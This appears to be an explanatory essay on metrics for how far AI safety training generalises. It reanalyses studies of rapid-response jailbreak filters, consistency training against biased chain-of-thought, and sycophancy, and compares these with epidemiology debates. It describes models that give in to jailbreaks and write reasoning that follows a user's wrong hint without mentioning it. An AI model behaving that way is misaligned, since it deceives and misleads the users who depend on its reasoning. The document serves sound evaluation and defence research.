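In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a developer could block new kinds of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They had a language model write many variations on each example, then used these to update a defence. They compared five defences on three chatbots. The best one fine-tuned a separate filter that screens requests before they reach the chatbot, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged.

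The researchers gave the filter one example of each of six jailbreak strategies, then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies (in distribution) and on attacks that used unseen variants of those strategies (the held-out shift). The filter reduced successful attacks by an average of 99.6% in distribution and 93.6% on the held-out shift. The abstract reports the same results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15.

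| Measure of the effect | In distribution | Unseen variants | Shifted effect divided by in-distribution effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 99.6% | 93.6% | 94% |
| Logarithm of the fold reduction | 5.5 | 2.7 | 49% |
| Fold reduction | 240 | 15 | 6% |

Depending on the metric, a reader could conclude from this table that almost all, half or almost none of the protection transferred. The logarithmic version counts how many times the filter halved attack success, which was almost eight times in distribution and almost four times on the unseen variants.

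The 94% figure is the least informative of the three, because relative reductions have little room to differ as they approach 100%. A filter that reduced successful attacks by 96% in distribution and 90% under the shift would also have a ratio of 94%, but its fold reductions would be 25 and 10, so it would have lost much less of its effect by either of the other measures. The loss is easier to see in the attacks that still succeed. With the study's filter, 0.4% of the original successes remained in distribution and 6.4% on the unseen variants, 16 times as many.

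The fold reduction has the opposite weakness, because when few attacks still succeed, one or two more can change it greatly.

The most relevant figure depends on how attackers behave. If each person tries one attack and gives up, the relative reduction is the share of successful attacks that the filter prevents. If attackers keep trying, and each attempt has an independent chance of success, the fold reduction is how many times more attempts they need on average. An attacker who succeeded half the time without the filter would need an average of about 500 attempts with a familiar strategy but only about 31 with an unseen variant.

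Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work better when each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to repair the system. They say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate if one harmful answer could cause great damage. A developer in that position should pay more attention to the remaining 6.4% than to the 93.6%.

The starting attack success rates appear only in charts, so readers can't calculate the retained share or the log-odds share from the text alone. The retained share would be 94% multiplied by B_shift/B_in. For example, it would be 47% if the unseen variants had originally succeeded half as often as the familiar attacks.

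### Bias-augmented consistency training: from 36% to 107%

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried to stop GPT-3.5 from following misleading hints in a question. For example, when a user suggested a wrong answer, the model often wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the suggestion. The researchers asked the model questions without hints, then added hints to the same questions and trained it to give its original answers. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

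The training used one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer, and the tests covered that kind and eight others. All the test questions came from datasets outside the training data, so the "trained bias" results are in distribution only for the kind of hint.

The paper's main measure is the biased reasoning rate, which is the share of answers that follow a wrong hint minus the share that match it by chance when the question contains no hint. The rate fell from 23% to 3% on the trained bias and from 43% to 27% on average across the held-out biases. A matched control, trained on the model's own answers to questions without hints, had rates of 16% on the trained bias and 38% on the held-out biases.

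| Measure of the effect | Trained bias | Held-out biases | Held-out effect divided by trained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the original model | 20 points | 16 points | 80% |
| Relative reduction from the original model | 86% | 37% | 43% |
| Gain over the control | 13 points | 11 points | 85% |
| Relative reduction from the control | 81% | 29% | 36% |

In points, four-fifths of the effect carried over. By relative reduction, less than half did, because the model was much more susceptible to the held-out biases from the start. Replacing the original model with the matched control raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the choice of baseline doesn't even move the two metrics in the same direction. (The 85% comes from rounded rates. The more precise rates in the paper's appendix give 81%.)

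For a user, the retained share of 80% fairly summarizes how many misled answers the training prevented, but it can easily be misread to mean that the model now ignores most unfamiliar hints. The biased reasoning rate was still 27%, and the 37% reduction makes clear that most of the original problem remained.

#### Log-odds need the original rates

Log-odds are unsuitable for the biased reasoning rate because it is a difference between two rates. Log-odds compare the number of items that failed with the number that didn't, and a difference between rates has no such counts. The difference can also be negative, if a model follows a wrong hint less often than chance, and log-odds are undefined for negative numbers.

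The appendix gives the original rates at which answers followed the hints. These fell from 35.5% to 15.6% on the trained bias and from 51.7% to 35.8% on the held-out biases.

| Measure of the effect | Trained bias | Held-out biases | Held-out effect divided by trained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in answers that follow the hint | 19.9 points | 15.9 points | 80% |
| Relative reduction in those answers | 56% | 31% | 55% |
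| Fall in log-odds | 1.09 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Relative rise in all other answers | 31% | 33% | 107% |

Subtracting chance agreement doesn't affect the retained share, because it lowers the rates before and after training by the same amount. It does lower the ratio of relative reductions, from 55% to 43%. Counting the answers that didn't follow the hint gives 107%, so on that measure the training worked slightly better on the held-out biases. The two ranges, 15.6% to 35.5% and 35.8% to 51.7%, don't overlap, so a change of scale can reverse the comparison.

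The log-odds share of 60% is a compromise, but it understates how close the trained model came to ignoring the trained hint. The metric uses zero as the best possible rate, even though a model that ignored every hint would still match the wrong suggested answer about 12.5% of the time by chance.

#### Three equal gains

The effect of the baseline is clearest in the results for individual biases. Training lowered the biased reasoning rate by 8 points for three of the held-out biases.

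| Misleading hint | Biased reasoning before | After | Relative reduction | Fall in log-odds of following the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 59% | 11% | 0.41 |
| A wrong answer attributed to the model itself | 33% | 25% | 26% | 0.36 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 6% | 58% | 0.46 |

(The last column uses the appendix, which seems to have swapped the labels of the first and third hints. The table corrects for this.)

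The retained share is about 40% for all three shifts. By relative reduction, training worked five times better against the irrelevant fact than against the flawed argument. By log-odds, the three effects are again similar, with the smallest for the wrong answer attributed to the model.

Chua and colleagues call the flawed argument a failure case and suggest that the model copied bad reasoning from the prompt instead of anchoring on an answer. That may be right, but part of the contrast with the other two comes from dividing the same gain by a much larger baseline. The tendency to judge answers by their order is a clearer failure. The biased reasoning rate was 51% before training and 49% afterwards, slightly worse than the control's 48%, so the result looks weak under any metric.

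### Later consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also introduced a version that trains the model's internal activity, not its answers, to be the same with and without the misleading text. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but training on answers reduced jailbreaks more.

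*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods that act on internal activity and tested four more kinds of failure. Averaged over five models, the new methods left 1.9% and 19% of the original biased reasoning on held-out sycophancy tests. These are relative reductions of about 98% and 81%, or 53-fold and 5-fold, so here too the choice of ratio changes how different the methods look.

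Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one failure reduces others. They report that training on answers to jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, and that one of the internal methods, trained on sycophancy, also reduced jailbreaks. But they used a different kind of measure for each failure: the fraction of bias remaining for sycophancy, a plain success rate for jailbreaks, an average rating for frustrated behaviour, and a difference in compliance for a fourth failure. Readers can compare training methods on any one failure, but they would have to convert the results to a common scale to decide which failure a method transferred to best.

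One of the negative results is negative under every metric, because it is a change for the worse. Some models produce text that resembles distress after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. Training on answers almost eliminated this behaviour in the model tested, while all three internal methods made it more common, even though they were used to train against it.

### Methods A and B under every metric

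This table applies all the metrics to the running example. Its ceiling model fails on 5% of shifted items, and effective robustness uses the invented line from earlier.

| Metric | Method A | Method B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under the shift | **15%** | 20% | How often does the model fail on unfamiliar requests? |
| Gain under the shift | **15 points** | 10 points | How many failures per 100 unfamiliar requests did training prevent? |
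| Relative reduction under the shift | **50%** | 33% | What fraction of the original failures there did training remove? |
| Share of the attainable gain | **60%** | 40% | How close did training come to the result of training on shifted data? |
| Raw gap | +5 points | **−20 points** | How far is the familiar test from predicting the unfamiliar one? |
| Difference of differences | 35 points | **10 points** | How many points of improvement did not carry over? |
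| Retained share | 30% | **50%** | How many points did the model gain under the shift for each point gained in distribution? |
| Ratio of relative reductions | 0.60 | **1.00** | Did training remove the same fraction of failures on both test sets? |
| Log-odds share | 0.34 | **0.66** | Did the odds of failure fall by the same factor on both test sets? |
| Effective robustness | −4.6 points | **+2.2 points** | Is the model safer under the shift than its in-distribution result predicts? |

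(Bold marks the result that most readers would take as better. For the raw gap, B's large negative value only looks better to someone who wants the shifted failure rate to be the lower one. As a prediction error, A's 5 points are smaller.)

A's model is safer on both test sets, but A wins on only the first four metrics and B wins on the other six. The first four depend only on a method's results under the shift. The other six measure those results relative to the in-distribution ones, so A's much larger in-distribution improvement sets a higher standard for A than for B.

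Changing from points to ratios or log-odds changes how high the standard for full transfer is, but doesn't remove this problem. Each row of the next table gives the failure rate that would count as full transfer if a method's in-distribution effect were applied to the shifted baseline of 30%.

| Effect assumed to carry over unchanged | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | −20% | 10% |
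| Relative reduction | 5% | 20% |
| Change in log-odds | 3.1% | 16% |
| Measured failure rate | 15% | 20% |

Under the first standard, A would need a failure rate of −20% to show full transfer, which is impossible. Under the second, B transferred fully because its predicted and measured failure rates are both 20%. Under the third, neither model transferred fully. In all three rows, A's measured failure rate is further from its target than B's is from its own, even though A's rate is lower.

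A developer choosing a model to release should therefore use the first four metrics, together with over-refusal and general usefulness. The other metrics are more relevant to someone studying why training generalizes, or deciding whether an in-distribution test can replace a more expensive one. Even a researcher should hesitate to say that B generalizes better, because its advantage on these metrics may be due only to its training having stopped sooner.

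### Whether relative effects carry over better

Choosing between points and ratios would be easier if effects measured in one of them usually stayed the same across test sets. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about the same question in medicine, namely which measure of a drug's effect in a trial best predicts its effect in patients with a different risk.

Many people favour relative measures. In medicine, it is common to multiply the relative reduction from a trial by a patient's own risk. If a drug prevents a third of heart attacks, a patient with a 30% risk can expect a reduction of 10 percentage points, and one with a 3% risk can expect a reduction of 1 point. Supporters point out that the absolute benefit has to shrink as the risk approaches zero, because a drug can't prevent more heart attacks than would have happened. They also cite comparisons of many trials, in which risk differences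 have generally varied more than risk ratios.

Critics reply that these comparisons are less conclusive than they look. Statistical tests can be better at detecting variation on one scale than on another, so a ratio may seem stable only because the test was too weak to detect its variation. There is also more than one possible ratio, which raises again Sheps's question of whether to count the living or the dead.

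Some mechanisms also produce constant differences. Suppose 10% of the requests in every test set use a particular trick that always defeats the untrained model, and training fixes that trick and nothing else. The failure rate will fall by 10 points on every test set. That is a relative reduction of 17% where the baseline is 60% and 67% where it is 15%, even though the model applied the same fix equally well on both.

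Other statisticians prefer the odds ratio, the factor by which a treatment changes the odds, because it can stay constant at any baseline without predicting an impossible rate. The objection is that when a population contains groups with different baselines, the overall odds ratio can differ from the ratio within each group, even if that ratio is the same in every group. Suppose training divides the odds of failure by nine on every request. On a test set where the untrained model fails half the time on every request, the failure rate falls from 50% to 10%. On a mixed set, where the untrained model fails 90% of the time on half the requests and 10% of the time on the rest, those rates fall to 50% and 1.2%. The average falls from 50% to 25.6%, so the overall odds fall by a factor of only 2.9. The log-odds share would be 49%, even though the odds fell by the same factor on every request.

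Both camps broadly agree that the final decision should rest on absolute numbers. A doctor who uses a relative reduction to predict how much a drug will help a patient still needs the absolute change in risk to decide whether the drug is worth its side effects. Likewise, a developer needs to know how many failures a method would prevent among real requests before accepting more over-refusal.

Researchers can compare the metrics using any study that reports several shifts. Janiak and colleagues' results for ORPO are a small example. ORPO lowered the rate of harmful answers from 17.4% to 7.4% in distribution. The next table lists the rate we would expect on each shifted set, given its baseline (57.9% for BeaverTails and 91.4% for DataAdvisor), if this effect carried over unchanged.

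| Effect assumed to carry over unchanged | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 47.9% | 81.4% |
| Change in log-odds | 34.3% | 80.1% |
| Relative reduction | 24.6% | 38.9% |
| Measured rate after training | 39.0% | 50.1% |

Log-odds gave the best prediction for BeaverTails, and the relative reduction gave the best one for DataAdvisor. Both measured rates fell between the prediction that held the gain in points constant, which was too pessimistic, and the one that held the relative reduction constant, which was too optimistic. A developer facing a similar shift might use those two predictions as a rough range. But one method and two shifts are weak evidence for this, and the unusually mild in-distribution requests in that study may have affected all the predictions.
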